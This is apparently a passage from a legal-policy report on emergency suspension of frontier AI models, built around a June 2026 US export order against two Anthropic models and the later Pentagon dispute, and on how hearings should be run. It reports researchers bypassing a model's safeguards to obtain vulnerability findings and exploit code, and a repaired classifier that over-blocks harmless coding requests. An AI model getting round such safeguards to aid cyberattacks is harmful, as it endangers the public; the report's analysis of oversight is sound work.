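The 90 days that the Supreme Court accepted for a banker would be too long for AI, because models become outdated quickly. Fourteen days would be a reasonable starting point. President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access to test a new model, and checking a single suspected fault should usually take less time than testing the whole model. If the limit is very short, though, officials who haven't finished their tests may assume the worst, as the Court warned in *Mallen*.

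For that reason the order should lapse automatically unless somebody outside the authority extends it. Anthropic has proposed something similar, with provisional measures that end unless a court upholds them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer suffers if an official fails to act, whereas with automatic expiry the authority would. A dangerous model could, however, return to service because a lawyer missed a deadline. The statute could allow one brief extension, perhaps a week, if the authority shows with written evidence that the danger continues and that it did not cause the delay. It should also forbid a second emergency order on the same facts, so that the authority cannot keep renewing the first one indefinitely.

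Whoever signs a suspension order should be senior enough to answer for a mistake and close enough to the evidence to understand it. A cabinet secretary meets the first requirement but may depend entirely on a briefing, and may also have political reasons to hurt or spare the company. One solution is to require two signatures, with the authority's chief technical officer certifying the facts and its head deciding whether they justify a suspension. Consulting other departments, as the bill requires, could provide useful intelligence but might take hours, so the statute should let the authority act first and consult the same day if the danger is immediate.

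A judge could also review the papers within a day, without hearing the developer, much as judges approve search warrants. This would provide some of the independent scrutiny that the grand jury provided in *Mallen*. A judge who sees only the government's evidence will rarely refuse approval, but officials are more likely to write down their reasons properly if they know a judge will read them. The developer would then have specific reasons to contest at the hearing.

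## What happened when the US government stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took a step very close to an emergency suspension. It used export-control law, which restricts what people in the United States may send or reveal to foreigners. Anthropic shut off two models in response, and most users could not reach them for 18 days.

### From launch to return

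Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

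Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national's access to the two models, inside or outside the United States, including that of its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed in service.

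Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its other Mythos partners, in the US and abroad, would get the model back. Fable had been on sale for three days before the order, so it spent most of its first three weeks offline.

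### Two accounts of the flaw

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and what happened next.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks considered the flaw grave and said it made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

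Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. The eight models it named included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI.

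Anthropic's claim is easier to check than Sacks's because Anthropic named the models that matched Fable. If anyone could get the same help from a weaker model, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The first demonstration of a bypass also shows only the minimum it can do, so officials who had just learned of the technique could reasonably fear that a determined attacker would get more out of it.

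According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is the most awkward evidence for the government, because Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department treated as inadequate in its order.

Whether Anthropic refused a request matters because a clear request to repair the model by a certain date would have been an informal version of the notice and chance to comply that licence holders normally get. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement and called the order a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might refuse to withdraw a product but be willing to repair it. A written notice would have shown what the officials asked for.

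Anthropic also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to act on. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. An authority could use a score like this as an objective trigger for a suspension, but it should set the threshold itself because the companies drafting the standard are among those the authority would restrain.

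### A licence requirement imposed overnight

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American goods and technologies need an export licence, usually by publishing rules. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that certain transactions now require a licence. The bureau does not have to consult the public first.

Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, which the article called unprecedented. Rozenshtein wrote that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

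Legally, Commerce created a licence requirement rather than suspending a licence. By Friday evening, Anthropic needed permission for much of the business it had been lawfully running that afternoon. The effect was the same as a suspension, but many of the legal protections apply only to those who already hold a licence.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did little to clarify the legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order also covered Canadians and Germans, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it meant. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

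A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. The export rules cover sending technology abroad, as well as "deemed exports", in which somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. But a person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

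The government has two possible answers. The first concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If distillation can extract a model's abilities, giving access to the model might amount to slowly releasing the technology. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

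Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This argument is more persuasive, but it supports a narrower order than the one Commerce issued, blocking only the dangerous answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from safe ones, which is disputed.

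Export law fits a model's weights best. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw. Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face. His view has some credibility because he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, though he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

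Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, officials acting under the Export Control Reform Act need not follow sections 553 to 559 of Title 5, including the requirement in section 558(c) to give notice and a chance to comply. The exemption also covers the sections that people normally use to challenge an agency in court. The main exception is that the government must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. A company that defied a letter like the one Anthropic received would therefore have a firmer right to a hearing than one that obeyed it, as would also be the case under the AI Kill Switch Act.

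Anthropic could still have argued that it was owed due process, because Congress cannot exempt anyone from the Constitution. Judges will also usually hear a claim that officials clearly exceeded their powers under the statute. But the exemption creates a problem for any future licensing regime, because officials could avoid all of a licence's procedural protections, however good, by sending an export letter instead. An AI statute would have to prevent this, perhaps by making its own emergency procedure the only way to stop a licensed model on safety grounds.

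### The terms of the return and the customer's lawsuit

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

At the same time, the company promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove.

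It is hard to tell which of these commitments were conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic said its commitments combined existing work with new proposals, so it may have volunteered some of them. But staff and computing power for government research have little to do with repairing one bypass. If officials demanded these resources, they used a safety order to obtain something that no statute required. Another developer with a similar flaw would not know whether repairing it would be enough to get an order lifted.

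The shutdown also affected businesses that had built products on Fable. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for lawyers and has Canadian developers working from Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed harm that was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that it could never regain the competitive position it lost while the model was unavailable.

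Legion LegalTech said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It also argued that Fable and its answers might count as "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions to protect the free exchange of ideas.

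Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export or whether Commerce owed anyone a hearing. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended, if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate. But the plaintiff has to keep the suit going, and a customer that has its product back has little reason to pay for a test case, so short orders can escape review even if they are unlawful.

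### Scoring the order as a suspension

The following table compares the June order with what a well-designed emergency suspension would provide.

| Requirement | A proper emergency suspension | The June order | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A few hours to reply, if the danger allows | The letter took effect on arrival; officials say they had already asked for a repair | Partly, if the officials are right |
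| Reasons | A written explanation of the danger | The letter gave no details of the security concern | No |
| Evidence | The main evidence, given to the developer with the order | Only verbal evidence from the government at first; a joint review followed | Partly, but late |
| Scope | The narrowest measure that removes the danger | All foreign nationals and all uses of both models | No |
| Duration | A short fixed period, then automatic expiry | No published end date; lifted after 18 days | No, though it was fairly short |
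| Review | A prompt hearing before somebody independent | Negotiation with the department that issued the order | No |
| Conditions for return | Set out in the order and related to the fault | Settled in private talks | No |

The order's scope was odd, because the danger of a cyberattack does not depend on the attacker's nationality. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not. Commerce probably limited the order to foreigners because export law concerns them. It was also odd that the order covered Mythos. The reported bypass was a way round Fable's safeguards, whereas Mythos had fewer safeguards and was already restricted to trusted organisations. The bypass therefore gave Commerce no obvious new reason to withdraw Mythos from them, and Mythos was the first model it allowed back.

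A licensing authority could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a few days and to limit Fable's cybersecurity functions to vetted customers until then. If Anthropic had not complied, the authority could have suspended Fable alone. This would have left most users with a working model, unless the flaw proved much worse than Anthropic believed.

In fairness to Commerce, it had no statute designed for the purpose, and it ended the order in less time than many licensing agencies take to hold a hearing. The order lasted 18 days, only four days longer than the limit suggested above for an emergency suspension. But Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that the order would be short, and nothing in the procedure would have ended it if the talks had failed.

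The episode shows that the government can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours if the developer cooperates. It can't show whether doing so prevented any harm, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable in those 18 days. It also isn't a good guide to how other developers would react, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove noted, and had strong reasons to settle quickly. A developer with less to lose might have gone to court. If the model had been open-weight, no order could have recalled it.

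### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. The Pentagon had used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree, and Amodei publicly refused.

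On 27 February President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Congress had created such designations for cases where an adversary might sabotage sensitive military systems.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 requires the Secretary to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon completed its four-page risk analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Section 4713 of Title 41 normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond, but lets the Secretary act first if an urgent national security interest requires it. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received notice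 under Section 4713 on 4 March but did not receive the determination behind it until 19 March.

The courts have so far disagreed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concludes that officials punished the company for criticising the government and denied it due process. She applied the *Mathews* test and found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond.

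Judge Lin's ruling contains an unusually clear example of a mistake that a hearing would have prevented. The Pentagon's analysis wrongly assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company cannot reach models on the Pentagon's systems, as it could have explained in a single letter, and the government had stopped disputing this by the time she ruled. She also found that nine departments and agencies had violated section 558(b), which forbids agencies to impose sanctions that the law does not authorise. A similar claim against the June order would have had to overcome the exemption for export controls.

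The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under section 4713. In April it declined to pause the designation, contrasting the financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

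Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The section 4713 designation still stands. It bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in certain sensitive Pentagon work but lets them do other business with the company, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April.

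Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk.

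The D.C. Circuit's ruling should worry anyone drafting an emergency power for AI. The Pentagon had negotiated with Anthropic for months and allowed up to six months to phase out its products, yet the majority accepted that the matter was too urgent for advance notice. Courts may defer less when the government shuts down a product on the open market than when it chooses what the military buys, but a statute that doesn't define "urgent" may still let officials decide what the word means.

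### The risk of political retaliation

The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence critics have that officials would use a power to stop AI models against companies they dislike. One federal judge found that officials retaliated against Anthropic in February and March, but the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in the designation it reviewed.

The evidence about June is thinner. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and said it vindicated his decision to expel the company from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and Just Security could not see why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. But the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, and Commerce lifted the order in under three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan,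 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), though a request is much milder than an order.

This falls well short of proving retaliation. But because Commerce acted by a private letter without specific reasons, it had little to show that it acted for safety alone. That uncertainty can do harm even if the officials' motives were good. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best model overnight may decide not to criticise the government.

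Since officials can evidently stop a model without a licensing statute, it would be more useful to find ways to make misuse of that power easier to detect. For example, before suspending a model for a dangerous ability, an authority could have to try the same demonstration on a few comparable models and publish the results when it is safe. If the other models could not do the same thing, the authority would have good evidence that this one was unusually dangerous. If they could, it would have to explain why it was acting against only one company. The test need not cause much delay, since Anthropic had already made a similar comparison by the evening of 12 June.

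## Choosing who decides and holding the hearing

In June 2026 Anthropic argued its case to the same department that had stopped its models. A licensing statute could let a developer argue its case to a different body. Congress might leave the decision with the licensing authority, create an independent tribunal like those that hear medical and aviation cases, or require the authority to go to a federal court. It could also assign suspension and revocation to different bodies.

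### Three possible deciders

| | Licensing authority | Independent tribunal | Federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks, if it has permanent members | Days for a temporary order, often a year or more for a full trial |
| Expertise | High, if it can hire and keep engineers | High, if some members are engineers | Low at first, though judges can appoint experts |
| Independence | Low, because it brought the case | Depends on who can dismiss its members | High, because judges serve for life |
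| Secrets | Staff with security clearances can work with the intelligence agencies every day | Members would need clearances and a secure place to work | Judges can read classified evidence, but courts normally work in public |

The authority is well placed to order a short suspension because it already holds the evidence, has engineers who understand it, and can act the same day. But the officials who decide will usually have approved the investigation, and may find it embarrassing to conclude that the developer was right. A developer can probably survive a mistaken suspension of 14 days, but after a mistaken revocation its researchers and customers may have left long before anyone corrects the error.

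Revocation is also never urgent, because once a suspension has stopped the dangerous activity, the public loses almost nothing if the licence ends two months later. That leaves time for a slower and more independent decision-maker. The questions are often less technical than in a suspension. Judges regularly decide whether managers lied about a test, but they have little experience of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run for the next ten days.

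### One body may investigate and decide

The U.S. Constitution doesn't require the body that decides on a penalty to be separate from the one that investigated, even for a suspension. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board suspected that Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and split fees. The board investigated at a closed hearing, where Larkin's lawyer could watch but not cross-examine witnesses. It then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend him, but a lower court blocked that hearing.

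The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the board. It presumed that officials are honest and can judge a case fairly after investigating it, noting that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may also preside at the trial. It recognised that the risk of bias is too high when the decider has a financial interest in the result, or when the licence holder has personally abused or criticised the decider. It also mentioned an appeals court's objection to a Federal Trade Commission member whose speech suggested he had partly made up his mind. A developer could object similarly to an official who had publicly celebrated its troubles.

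Wisconsin's law treated suspension and revocation differently, much as Congress might. The board could suspend a doctor for no more than two consecutive three-month periods. To revoke the licence, it had to find probable cause and send the case to the district attorney, who could sue for revocation. The Court therefore approved the combined powers in a case about a temporary suspension, though its reasoning does not depend on that.

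Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call the ruling "embarrassingly poorly reasoned" and doubt that agencies should be able to judge cases they have brought. Congress can require more separation between prosecuting and judging than the Constitution does. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not advise on the decision, although the agency's heads may take part in both. These rules apply only if another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", so an AI statute should include those words.

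In Minnesota, one government lawyer commonly presents a licensing case while another advises the board that decides it, according to Mitchell Hamline (2015). An AI authority would find it harder to divide its engineers this way than its lawyers. If only six of its staff can interpret a difficult test and all six worked on the investigation, none are left to advise whoever decides the case.

### Fines and juries

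Congress has less freedom to choose who imposes fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, accused an investment adviser, George Jarkesy, of fraud. The agency heard the case itself and fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil case that common-law courts traditionally heard.

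The Court held that the SEC's claim was of that kind, mainly because of the remedy. The SEC sought a payment meant to punish or deter rather than to restore the earlier position, and only those courts could enforce such a payment. The charge also closely resembled common-law fraud. The Court then held that the case fell outside the "public rights" exception, which lets Congress give agencies certain matters such as immigration, customs and public benefits.

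Withdrawing a licence is probably different from imposing an agency fine, because its main purpose is to protect the public from somebody unsafe. It also has a much longer history. For about a century before the 1970s, domestic regulatory agencies could suspend or revoke a licence or subsidy, or order somebody to stop an activity, but with few exceptions they could not impose fines. A licence also resembles a public benefit, because it is a permission the government grants.

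The SEC had fined Jarkesy and barred him from the industry, but the Supreme Court's holding concerned only the civil penalties (Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues, 2024). A federal judge addressed industry bars in January 2026. Michael and David Sztrom, father-and-son investment advisers, had settled a fraud case in federal court when the SEC opened a second, in-house case to bar them from the industry. Judge Christopher Cooper held that *Jarkesy* limits fines but leaves the agency free to impose suspensions and bars, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). He also rejected the Sztroms' due process claim and their claim that only a court could hear the case (Venable, *Federal Court Upholds SEC's Ability to Pursue Industry Bars*, 2026).

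One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and some of them have read *Jarkesy* more broadly. Gilbert Orbea, whose organisation filed a brief supporting agency powers in a later case, gives an example in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*. A court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that told a tax company to stop deceptively advertising its service as free, although the order imposed no fine.

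The authority's reasons for a suspension could therefore matter. The Supreme Court treated the SEC's fines as punishment partly because the statutes tied them to culpability, deterrence and repeat offending. Those factors closely resemble the intent, concealment and repetition that should influence an AI developer's long-term sanction. An authority that suspends a company for a fixed 60 days to deter other developers is likely to face a demand for a jury trial. It could answer that demand much better if the suspension lasted until an outside test confirmed the repair. It could still consider concealment as a reason to distrust the developer's later reports.

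The type of breach affects whether an agency can impose a fine without a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* explains that the Supreme Court did not overrule an older workplace safety case, in which the rules resembled "a detailed building code" and had no roots in common law. Arnold & Porter (2025) reported that one appeals court had relied on similar reasoning to uphold a $1,900 aviation penalty for badly packaged hazardous materials. But in an opinion by Judge Duncan (2026), another appeals court cancelled a $19,192 penalty for selling unauthorised vapes because no jury had heard the case. A fine for missing an AI evaluation would be more like the packaging penalty, while a fine for lying about the result would be like a penalty for fraud.

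In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a process that lets an agency keep a role in fining companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. Under the statute, the company could refuse to pay, and the government could then collect only by winning a new jury trial that gave no weight to the agency's findings.

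An AI statute could copy the arrangement, but the Court relied partly on a rule that stops the agency from holding an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. An AI authority bound by the same rule might be unable to count an untested fine as an earlier breach when it sought a suspension, and would then have to prove that breach again.

The Supreme Court may soon change the scope of the public rights exception in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about an agency's power to penalise a farm for its treatment of temporary foreign workers. The justices seemed divided when they heard the case on 10 November 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). If the Court narrows the exception, developers will have a new argument against letting an agency withdraw licences too.

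### Whether a tribunal can be independent

A separate tribunal looks like a good compromise, but in the United States its independence is now doubtful. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging the misconduct or neglect that the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled for him on 29 June by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority treated in-house hearings as executive power, which officials must exercise under the President's control. The President can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar bodies at will.

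The Court left open whether Congress can still protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) notes that the position of administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies, is also unsettled. Congress could call its AI tribunal a court to protect its members, but the justices might not accept this. Until the question is settled, a President who disliked a developer might be able to dismiss the members who ruled for it.

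Samuel Estreicher, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners. His article *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) suggests three remedies. Congress could make the tribunal's decisions advisory until a court has considered the case afresh. It could have courts or department heads appoint the adjudicators. Or it could create a body that only decides cases, makes no rules and depends on a court to enforce its orders. Estreicher thinks the advisory version is the safest legally but would offer less assurance of independence and make it hard to attract good people.

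He also argues that ordinary federal courts cannot take over all of this work, because there are too many routine cases and judges are generalists. The concern about caseload hardly applies to frontier AI. There might be a dozen licensed developers in the country, and a single courthouse could probably hear every revocation case that arose in a decade.

### Dividing the decisions

For these reasons, the authority should be able to suspend a licence for up to 14 days, and a federal court should decide on longer suspensions and revocation. Besides Wisconsin's, the Communications Act provides some precedent for this, since it lets a federal court revoke a broadcaster's licence after finding that the broadcaster broke antitrust law.

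If the statute divides decisions by the length of the sanction, rather than giving all suspensions to one body and all revocations to another, the judge can hear the evidence once and choose whether to impose conditions, a longer suspension or revocation.

Federal courts already follow a timetable that would suit licence suspensions. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, though the judge can extend it. The judge can then hear both sides and decide whether to restrain the defendant until the trial. In an AI case, the judge would use that first hearing to decide whether the suspension should continue. Congress should also require the full trial to start within about 60 days, because a developer that waits a year under suspension will in effect have lost its licence.

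This arrangement would not guarantee a sceptical decision-maker. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic, and many judges will hesitate to contradict officials who warn of a catastrophe. But judges cannot lose their jobs for ruling in the developer's favour.

### Charges and disclosure

The hearing begins with a written statement of charges. It should name the licence condition, describe the evidence and state the sanction the authority wants. It should also identify the model by a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model's weights and changes if anybody alters them. Product names are not precise enough, because a developer may update a model several times without renaming it.

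The fingerprint covers only the weights, but a hosted model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, safety filters and the tools it can use. As soon as a developer receives the charges, it should have to preserve all of these, along with the relevant usage records. If it fails to, the judge could assume that the missing material would have hurt its case.

Models will often change between the charge and the hearing, sometimes because the developer has fixed the fault. The judge should examine the preserved version to decide whether there was a breach, and the current version before choosing a sanction. Otherwise a developer could avoid a finding of breach by updating the model just before the hearing. A real repair should still reduce the sanction, and may make suspension unnecessary.

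Each side then has to show the other its evidence, including results that weaken its own case. If the authority ran a test 20 times and found the dangerous behaviour twice, the developer needs to know about the other 18 runs. The developer's disclosure matters just as much, since it has most of the information. Perez recommends giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop an AI system depends.

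Rivals could learn a great deal from some of this material, such as the developer's training methods, so the judge should be able to close parts of the hearing and restrict access to documents to outside lawyers and experts. The authority's experts can examine the model on the developer's own computers, which avoids creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

The authority also has reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its next model to answer them without making it any safer. The developer's outside experts should still see the questions, because nobody can challenge a test they haven't seen. The drawback is that the authority would then need to replace the questions.

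### Expert evidence

A language model can respond differently to the same question asked twice, so two honest laboratories may disagree. If a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts and each laboratory tries 50 times, one may see dangerous help while the other sees none.

chance that a laboratory sees it at least once = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

chance that only one of the two laboratories sees it = 2 × 64% × 36% ≈ 46%

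The laboratories would therefore disagree almost half the time about whether the model ever gives such help, even though neither made a mistake. Each would need about 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A judge can conclude little from a developer's claim that it could not reproduce a result without knowing how many times the developer tried.

Results also depend on the tester's skill, since an expert who has spent months learning to get round a model's safeguards may succeed where another fails. Each report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, the model version and settings, the tools it could use, and enough of the transcripts for the other side to repeat the work. The experts could also run the disputed test together before the hearing, so that the judge hears only about what they still disagree on.

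Many evaluators depend on developers for fees, early access to models or future work. An evaluator that testifies against a developer may worry about losing all three, and developers will prefer one that always finds models safe. The government's testers aren't neutral either if they belong to the department that brought the case. The judge could appoint an independent expert, paid through a levy on all licensed developers. The statute should also prevent a developer from cutting off an evaluator because of its testimony. Some conflicts of interest would remain because the field is small, and most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to or have friends who do.

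An agency hearing can usually admit written reports that a court would exclude as hearsay. When a report describes an AI test, the developer should be able to question whoever ran the test, since a setting that the report doesn't mention may have made the result wrong.

### Burden and standard of proof

The authority should have to prove its case, as the side asking for an order normally does. Courts have differed on how strong the proof must be. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an agency could bar a man from the investment industry on the balance of probabilities, because Congress had not set a higher standard. In 2001, Washington State's highest court required the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence before the state could revoke a doctor's licence.

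A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. The judge should revoke only if the charge is at least this likely to be true:

minimum probability = cost of wrongly revoking ÷ (cost of wrongly revoking + cost of wrongly leaving the licence in place)

If wrongly revoking a licence is as bad as wrongly leaving it in place, the regulator needs to be at least 50% sure that revocation is justified, which is the balance of probabilities. If wrongly revoking is three times as bad, the minimum rises to 75%.

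Revocation should require a higher standard of proof than suspension, even though the enormous harm a dangerous model might do seems to favour a low one. A judge who refuses to revoke a licence can still continue the suspension or impose strict conditions. These protect the public if the charge later proves true, and so reduce the harm from wrongly leaving the licence in place.

The authority could therefore suspend a licence for up to 14 days on probable cause, suspend it for longer if it proved its case on the balance of probabilities, and revoke it only on clear and convincing evidence. The highest standard would let some dishonest developers keep their licences, but the authority could still suspend those licences until the developers proved that their safety procedures worked.

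### The decision and the appeal

The judge should explain which charges the authority proved, why a milder sanction would not be enough and what the developer must do next. The decision should be detailed enough for the developer to know what to repair. If those details could help readers defeat a model's safeguards, the court may need to publish a shorter version.

Either side could then go to a federal appeals court. Appeals judges seldom overturn findings of fact, but they decide questions of law for themselves. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a developer would have a fair chance of winning an argument about what "deploy" means. The sanction should stay in force during the appeal unless a court pauses it, and the developer should keep the weights secure in case it wins.

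### Classified evidence

Some of the most important evidence may come from spies or from tests that the government wants to keep secret. The main American precedent involves Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, which in 2012 bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered work to stop. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the company was not shown the evidence against it.

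In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken the company's property without due process. Before the final order, Ralls should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The government could withhold the classified evidence. The court did not consider whether Ralls's wind farms were a threat to national security.

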